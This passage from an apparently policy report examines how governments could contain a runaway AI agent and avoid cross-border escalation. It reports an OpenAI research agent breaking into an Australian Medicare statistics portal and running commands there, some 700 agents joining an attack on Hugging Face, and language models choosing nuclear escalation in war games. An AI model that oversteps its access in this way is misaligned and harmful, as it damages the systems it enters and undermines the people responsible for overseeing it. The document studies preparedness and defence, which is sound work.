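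As with a single company's agent, halting is worthwhile when the chance that the agent is out of control exceeds the cost of halting divided by the loss prevented. Suppose suspending a widely used model for a day would cost its users 400 million euros and would prevent losses of 2 billion if the agent is out of control. Suspension is then worthwhile if the chance is above 20%. If tested substitutes at hospitals and banks cut the cost to 40 million euros, the threshold would fall to 2% and the government could act much earlier. When both suspending the model and leaving it running could cause deaths, officials need to compare expected deaths as well as money.

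Gruetzemacher similarly argues that leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know the country can cope with it. He gives priority to food, medicines and backup power. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* suggests that businesses keep a second model ready in case the government orders the first offline. That would help, but the second model might not have enough capacity if thousands of businesses switched to the same one at once.

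### Deciding that it is over

The end of an agent emergency is harder to recognise than the end of a flood, when officials can see the water go down. If an agent shows no activity, its copies may be gone, or some may be inactive on machines nobody has searched. Gruetzemacher therefore separates containment, which stops the agent from operating, from neutralising the threat, and says responders must finish both before lifting the restrictions. Otherwise, any remaining copies could start running again.

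None of the four governments appears to have published a test for declaring an all-clear. Such a test would need to be strict, since OpenAI's own staff overlooked a running version of the research model. A government could restore services in stages, starting with hospitals. It would keep the stolen credentials blocked and treat any attempt to use them as evidence that a copy had survived. Someone other than the developer should confirm the all-clear, because the developer loses money every day the suspension lasts.

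### How prepared are 24 countries?

The November 2026 study by the World Internet Conference compares 24 countries, including China, the US, the UK and three EU members. Its researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from public information and used the answers to grade 22 indicators from S (highest) to D. They count a grade of S or A as a "relatively stable" arrangement.

For emergency response, the questions are whether a country has a plan that covers AI, arrangements for its agencies to coordinate, exercises with AI scenarios, experience of real incidents, reviews afterwards and records of recovery. To get an A, a country needs the plan, at least one exercise or real incident, and at least one of the other three. Four of the indicators matter most for a runaway agent:

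| Indicator | Share of countries graded S or A |
|---|---|
| Spotting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Emergency response, recovery and review | About 40% |
| Sharing warnings across borders and holding joint exercises | Under 30% |
| Controlling deployment, including suspending or withdrawing systems | About one-fifth |

The countries are much better prepared to notice a problem than to stop a system. The study publishes no overall scores or rankings, so these figures don't show which country is best prepared.

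The grades can overstate or understate how prepared a country is. A country could earn an A with a written plan, a coordination rule and a single exercise, even if it had never tried to suspend a model. A secret plan earns nothing, and neither does a general cybersecurity rule that doesn't mention AI, however well it would work. The study also stops at 31 August 2026, before the US agencies published their practices for control incidents.

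### What governments have rehearsed

CISA held its first AI tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an invented crisis, in June 2024. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* reports that more than 50 experts from government and industry spent four hours discussing a cyberattack involving an AI-enabled system. They looked for ways to share information and improve their response plans. CISA used what it learned to write a playbook on how companies and government should work together, and planned a second exercise to test it.

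In each of RAND's "Day After" exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet ministers. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer the state had funded, for large numbers of cyberattacks. In the second round, a rival released an equally capable model that anyone could download, and the ministers lost the influence they had over the first developer.

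Without agreed thresholds, the officials spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. RAND had identified this problem a year earlier. The officials also depended on the developer's account of the risk, and acting against the company meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. National agencies didn't know which critical systems were most exposed, so they couldn't decide what to protect first. Participants found specific instructions for the most exposed organisations more useful than broad public warnings.

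Both scenarios began with human attackers, so neither tested what to do about an agent acting by itself. RAND's separate "Day After AGI" exercises come closer. Participants act as the senior committee of the US National Security Council and recommend a response to a crisis involving advanced AI. Companies are preparing too, but *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) describes planning for the public's reaction to a disaster rather than for containing an agent.

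A more useful exercise would start with a developer telling the government that it has revoked an agent's credentials but the agent is still running. Cloud companies and hospitals would take part, because they would have to carry out the government's orders or deal with the effects. Halfway through, the organiser would reveal that the hospitals' software depends on the model the ministers want to suspend. The exercise would end only when someone had signed the all-clear.

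### Are existing disaster plans enough?

A government could adapt the plans it already has for cyberattacks, power cuts and pandemics, since a separate plan for every new technology would be hard to maintain. This approach has worked before. In *Managing Response to Significant Cyber Incidents*, Hodgson, Clark-Ginsberg and colleagues (2022) explain that cyber response grew out of plans for other emergencies, such as natural disasters. Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) drew on counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning when they proposed ways for the US government to prepare for AI emergencies. The danger may also be distant, as experts disagree about when, if ever, active loss of control will become a significant risk (House of Lords Library).

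A common objection is that existing plans assume either a human attacker or a passive failure. Police can arrest a human attacker, and governments can threaten a state that sponsors one. Nobody can arrest a runaway agent, and unlike a storm or a broken transformer, it might look for a way around the repair.

This reply is partly right. Skilled human intruders also adapt and leave hidden ways back in, so security teams have long experience with opponents who resist removal. The bigger differences from a human intrusion are practical. The agent's owner may be both the best source of help and the party most at fault. The agent may run on the same model as the hospitals' software, or even the responders' own tools. Arresting or paying off whoever started the agent may not stop it.

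Most existing emergency arrangements therefore apply to AI too. An AI emergency needs the same chain of command, 24-hour contacts, public warnings and reviews as any other large emergency. A hospital that can work on paper for two days is better prepared for both a cyberattack and a suspended model. Governments could add a short AI annex to these plans, specifying the lead agency, the triggers, the people at each developer and cloud company who can carry out an order, the essential services that depend on each major model, and the test for declaring the emergency over. They would also need to check that the emergency team can work without the model it may have to switch off.

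## What if an agent's failure hits another country?

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicine broke into an Australian government website. Australia and the United States are allies and the damage was small, so the breach mainly embarrassed OpenAI. A similar break-in could do much more harm between countries that distrust each other, because the victim may mistake an agent's failure for a deliberate attack.

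### The Medicare breach

The agent ran on an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files, listed other files and created a small test file on the server.

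The portal holds figures such as total spending, and neither side has found evidence that the agent saw anyone's medical records. Acting prime minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). But *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that three other government systems may have been compromised.

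The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened:

| Period in 2026 | Days | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 | Probably nobody. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August. |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | OpenAI and, once staff read its email, the agency that runs the portal |
| 19 to 24 September | 5 | The prime minister's office as well |

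OpenAI sent its notice at 2:42 a.m. to an address where the public can report security flaws. The agency, Services Australia, found it almost 36 hours later during a daily check of the inbox, and took until 15 September to confirm the flaw.

In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), Anthony Albanese called the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable. He set up a taskforce to review the incident, referred it to a parliamentary committee and sought advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. The government plans AI safety legislation for 2027.

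OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) apologises for the breach and for the response. The company offered to work with Australia on how developers and governments should identify, disclose and respond to such incidents. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to a parliamentary inquiry and promised immediate incident reporting, according to Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*. Immediate reporting would have saved at most 29 of the 97 days, because OpenAI can't report an incident before it notices it.

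### How an accident could escalate

A journalist asked Albanese whether a state was behind the breach. By then OpenAI had already taken responsibility. Suppose instead that the victim finds the intrusion first, and that the agent's developer is in a rival country. The dispute could then develop like this:

1. The victim's logs show unfamiliar commands and a new file on a government server. An agent testing its access and a spy preparing to return can leave the same traces.
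2. The agent's instructions and reasoning would show whether anybody ordered the intrusion, but the developer holds those records abroad.
3. The victim suspects the developer's government. Under international law, a state is generally responsible for a private company's actions only if it directs or controls them. But the victim can't see whether it did.
4. The other government denies involvement. It may be telling the truth as it knows it, since even OpenAI probably didn't know about its breach for the first 54 days. If the company later admits that its agent was responsible, the earlier denial will look like a lie.
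5. The victim fears that the intruder will cause more damage, so it responds before it has the facts. It might impose sanctions or break into the foreign servers that the intrusion came from. The other country then sees an intrusion of its own.

Something similar to the first three steps happened in February 1998. Intruders broke into US military computers while the United States was preparing for possible strikes on Iraq, and some officials suspected Iraq. Within weeks, investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli.

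There is a good argument that such mistakes seldom lead to war. Political scientists such as Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen have found that states usually respond to cyberattacks with restraint. The NotPetya malware of 2017, which the US and British governments blamed on Russia's military, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. The United States responded with sanctions and criminal charges.

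Agents could weaken this restraint in two ways. They act quickly, so the victim has less time to investigate before the next intrusion. They can also act in large numbers. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and if as many entered a country's ministries on the same night, officials might reasonably wonder whether a military attack was about to follow. War is still much less likely than mistaken sanctions or a retaliatory cyberattack.

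### What would help the victim judge?

Suppose a foreign ministry in the middle of a dispute thinks there is a 70% chance that an intrusion was deliberate. A denial from the other government barely changes this, because a guilty government would deny it too. If guilty governments deny an attack 95% of the time and innocent ones always do, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate from 70% to 69%.

Logs are much better evidence. Suppose the developer hands over records of the agent's instructions and actions, and they match the victim's own records. If, to use invented figures, an innocent country could produce matching records 80% of the time and a guilty one could fake them 4% of the time, the estimated chance of guilt falls from 70% to about 10%. A victim should therefore ask for evidence that a guilty government would find hard to produce.

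The logs are only convincing if nobody could have rewritten them after the event. A developer could send an outside body a daily cryptographic fingerprint of its logs, a short code that no longer matches if anyone edits them. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about the logs' contents, but after an incident the outside body could use it to confirm that the logs were the originals.

Identifying the agent also helps, because the victim then knows whom to call. Any label on the agent's network traffic should carry a digital signature, because an attacker could copy an unsigned label to make an attack look like another company's accident.

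A known contact would have helped Australia most during the nine days after OpenAI's email. The UN opened a directory of national contacts for cyber incidents in 2024, and more than 100 countries have joined it. But the directory is for governments, so a developer would need to go through its own government or write to the victim's national cybersecurity centre. Both sides should test the contact by sending a message in the middle of the night.

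### Language models in simulated crises

Officials may turn to language models for advice when time is short, and researchers have tested how models behave in simulated crises. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers. They played 21 games, with six between each pair of models and one for each model against itself. The models could choose actions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

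At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of the games. No model surrendered or fully accommodated its opponent, though some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. In 86% of the games, an accident made an action go further than the model had intended. Deadlines and accidents are likely in a dispute over a runaway agent, so these results are a good reason not to let a model choose the response.

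A model's advice can also depend on which country it is advising. Jensen and colleagues tested seven models on 400 expert-written foreign-policy scenarios for a benchmark published in 2025. Qwen2 72B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models often recommended less escalation for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain. All seven models are now old, but a ministry could test its current model in the same way by swapping the countries' names in the scenarios.

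None of this shows how likely a real war is. A model loses nothing in a game and may treat it as fiction, and Payne's players were fighting each other from the start. Real leaders have advisers, voters and their own lives to think about. In a 2024 experiment, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' responses broadly agreed with the experts', but could be more aggressive and changed significantly with the scenario's details.

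These experiments also did not test whether a government would believe a foreign company that said its agent had acted alone. Researchers could study this by describing the same intrusion to two groups of officials and showing only one group the developer's logs.

### Earlier agreements on giving notice

States have agreed to warn each other about several other kinds of accident.

| Arrangement | What triggers a notice | Who receives it |
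|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents, 1971 | An accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could detonate a nuclear weapon | The other country, immediately |
| Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, 1986 | A release of radioactive material that may cross a border and affect another country's safety | Countries that may be affected and the International Atomic Energy Agency |
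| International Health Regulations, 2005 | A health event that meets at least two of four criteria: serious, unusual, likely to spread abroad, likely to lead to travel or trade restrictions | The World Health Organization, within 24 hours of the assessment |
| Hotlines | Nothing in particular. Either side may call. | The other side's leaders or military |

States wrote the 1986 convention after the Soviet Union failed to warn its neighbours about Chernobyl. Sweden discovered the accident two days later, when workers at one of its power plants set off a radiation alarm. Governments have a good reason to comply with the convention, because such alarms are likely to expose any large release they try to hide.

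The convention works less well when a government can dispute whether it applies. In 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, which scientists traced to the southern Urals. Russia denied that its Mayak nuclear plant was responsible and gave no notice. The levels over Europe were harmless, so Russia could also have argued that the convention did not apply.

Some governments keep quiet about incidents because they expect to be penalized for reporting them. South Africa promptly reported the Omicron variant of Covid-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from the region. A government deciding whether to report an agent's break-in might similarly expect sanctions or a ban on its companies' products.

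Hotlines have prevented misunderstandings when leaders were willing to use them. In June 1967, after Israel attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the US aircraft heading towards the area were only going to investigate. But a hotline doesn't help if the other side won't answer. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

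The closest precedent for a runaway agent may be a missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in March 2022. It carried no warhead and nobody died. India publicly acknowledged the accident two days later, and Pakistan complained that India had not warned it immediately. The two countries had already agreed to announce missile tests, but the agreement covered planned tests of ballistic missiles, and this was an accidental launch of a cruise missile.

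An agreement on agents would need a reporting trigger that is hard to dispute, such as an agent gaining unauthorised access to a foreign government's computers or to an essential service. The Medicare breach would have counted despite its small impact. The agreement should also protect a country that reports promptly, for example by stating that a notice is not an admission of responsibility.

An agreement would be harder to enforce for AI agents than for nuclear accidents. Radiation sets off alarms in other countries, but Australia did not know about the break-in until OpenAI reported it. Governments would therefore have to make developers search their records for intrusions abroad, which is more than most domestic reporting laws require.

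### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Macron of France hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories commit to sharing information and developing early warning systems. They recognise the value of classifying incidents consistently and sharing timely information on serious "AI control incidents" and warning signs. They also recognise that laws should clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses a border. Developers promise to build ways to shut down models they control.

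The Paris Call would have given OpenAI a reason to contact Australia sooner, but no deadline for doing so. It also creates no body to receive notices, since the signatories agreed only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French safety group, says the Call lacks enforcement power.

Six countries signed at first, and Macron counted 18 heads of state and government two weeks later. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google, Meta, China and the United States did not. A US company may therefore have promised to share information about an incident while its government has not. That is a problem if the victim wants to know whether the US government was involved.

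### The UN proposal and China's position

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that it would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, independent oversight of advanced models and help for countries that need it. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wants more openness about serious incidents and near misses, so that countries can learn from each other.

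The framework could reach countries that the Paris Call does not, including small states with little influence over developers. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, agreed that an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in her country. She also wants governments to be able to cut off a model in an emergency. But so far the framework is only a request. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to negotiate it.

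The next day, Guterres told the Security Council that AI must not become "a convenient alibi to bypass accountability", as Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports. He was speaking about warfare, but the same danger exists with agent accidents. If countries readily forgive them, a government could attack a rival and blame a runaway agent. A notice should therefore come with logs that the victim can check.

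China prefers to work through the UN. In Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun calls the UN the main channel for governing AI and wants countries to strengthen safeguards promptly so that AI does not get out of control. Later in September, after China and the United States had set up an AI dialogue, Guo said China was willing to keep communicating through it, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

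Guo did not promise in either statement to notify other countries if a Chinese company's agent broke into their systems. The bilateral dialogue is probably the quickest place to agree on such notification, because it involves only two governments and many of the leading developers are in their countries. The two governments could start by exchanging the names of officials who are on duty day and night.

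### An entry for a foreign ministry

The entry below uses the five-point scales from Britain's National Risk Register. The country and figures are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scenario | During a dispute over fishing rights, an agent from a company in a neighbouring country breaks into our port authority's computers. We mistake it for an attack and retaliate. |
| Likelihood | 3 out of 5. We expect ten break-ins by foreign agents in five years. One in ten should involve a rival's company, one in five of those should happen during a dispute, and we would wrongly retaliate in one in ten of those cases. That makes 2% over five years. Confidence is very low. |
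| Impact | 4 out of 5. Both countries impose sanctions and attack each other's computers. Trade through the port stops for weeks. |
| Safeguards | (1) A 24-hour contact at each major developer and in its government, tested every three months. (2) An agreement with the neighbour to exchange logs within 24 hours. (3) No accusation or retaliation for 72 hours, unless lives are in danger. |
| Residual risk | Likelihood 2, impact 4. The safeguards should prevent three in four mistaken retaliations, which leaves 0.5%. |
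| Signs of an accident | The intruder collects data of no military value. Unrelated organisations in other countries report the same activity. The developer can explain the task. |
| Owner | Head of cyber diplomacy. The national cybersecurity centre assesses the evidence. |
| Reopen the entry if | A dispute begins, a contact fails to answer a test, or a foreign agent enters a government system. |
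| Review | Every six months |

The 72-hour rule is probably the best safeguard, but also the hardest to keep, because if the attack is real, waiting gives the attacker three days. The rule should therefore delay only actions against the other country, and let the port authority disconnect its computers and shut the intruder out immediately.

The likelihood score depends heavily on how often the government would retaliate by mistake, which nobody knows. If it did so in one case in three instead of one in ten, the five-year chance would rise to nearly 7% and the score to 4. Exercises with the ministers who would make the decision could improve the estimate of this rate.

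The ministry also needs an entry for incidents caused by a company in its own country. The main safeguard in this case is a rule that the company must tell the ministry quickly, so that the ministry doesn't issue a false denial.

### How much should governments keep secret?

Governments have some good reasons for secrecy. Publishing details of a break-in before anyone has fixed the flaw would help criminals copy the break-in. A detailed account may also reveal what a country's security agencies can detect. The Australian documents show that staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Other reasons for secrecy are less defensible, such as avoiding embarrassment or protecting a national AI company.

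Openness helps other countries that use the same software or model. It also makes it harder for two governments to cover up an incident their citizens ought to know about. A secret that leaks during a dispute can be especially damaging, because people will assume the government had something to hide.

A reasonable compromise is to give the affected country the technical details in confidence within 24 hours, then publish a summary once the flaw is fixed or after 30 days, whichever comes first. The 1986 convention similarly lets a country mark information as confidential but still requires it to give notice. Australia managed to tell the public five days after the prime minister's office learned of the breach, but the emails revealing the government's own delays came out two months later, after a senator asked for them.

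Spying is the hardest case because intelligence services can use agents too, and no government will agree to report its own espionage. The 1986 convention avoided a similar problem by making notice of nuclear weapons accidents voluntary, though the five recognised nuclear powers said they would give it. An agreement on agents would probably need an exemption for intelligence work, but then a victim that received no notice could not tell whether an intelligence service was using the agent or its developer had lost control of it without noticing. Governments could at least exclude nuclear command systems, hospitals and power grids from the exemption, since a misunderstanding there would be most dangerous.
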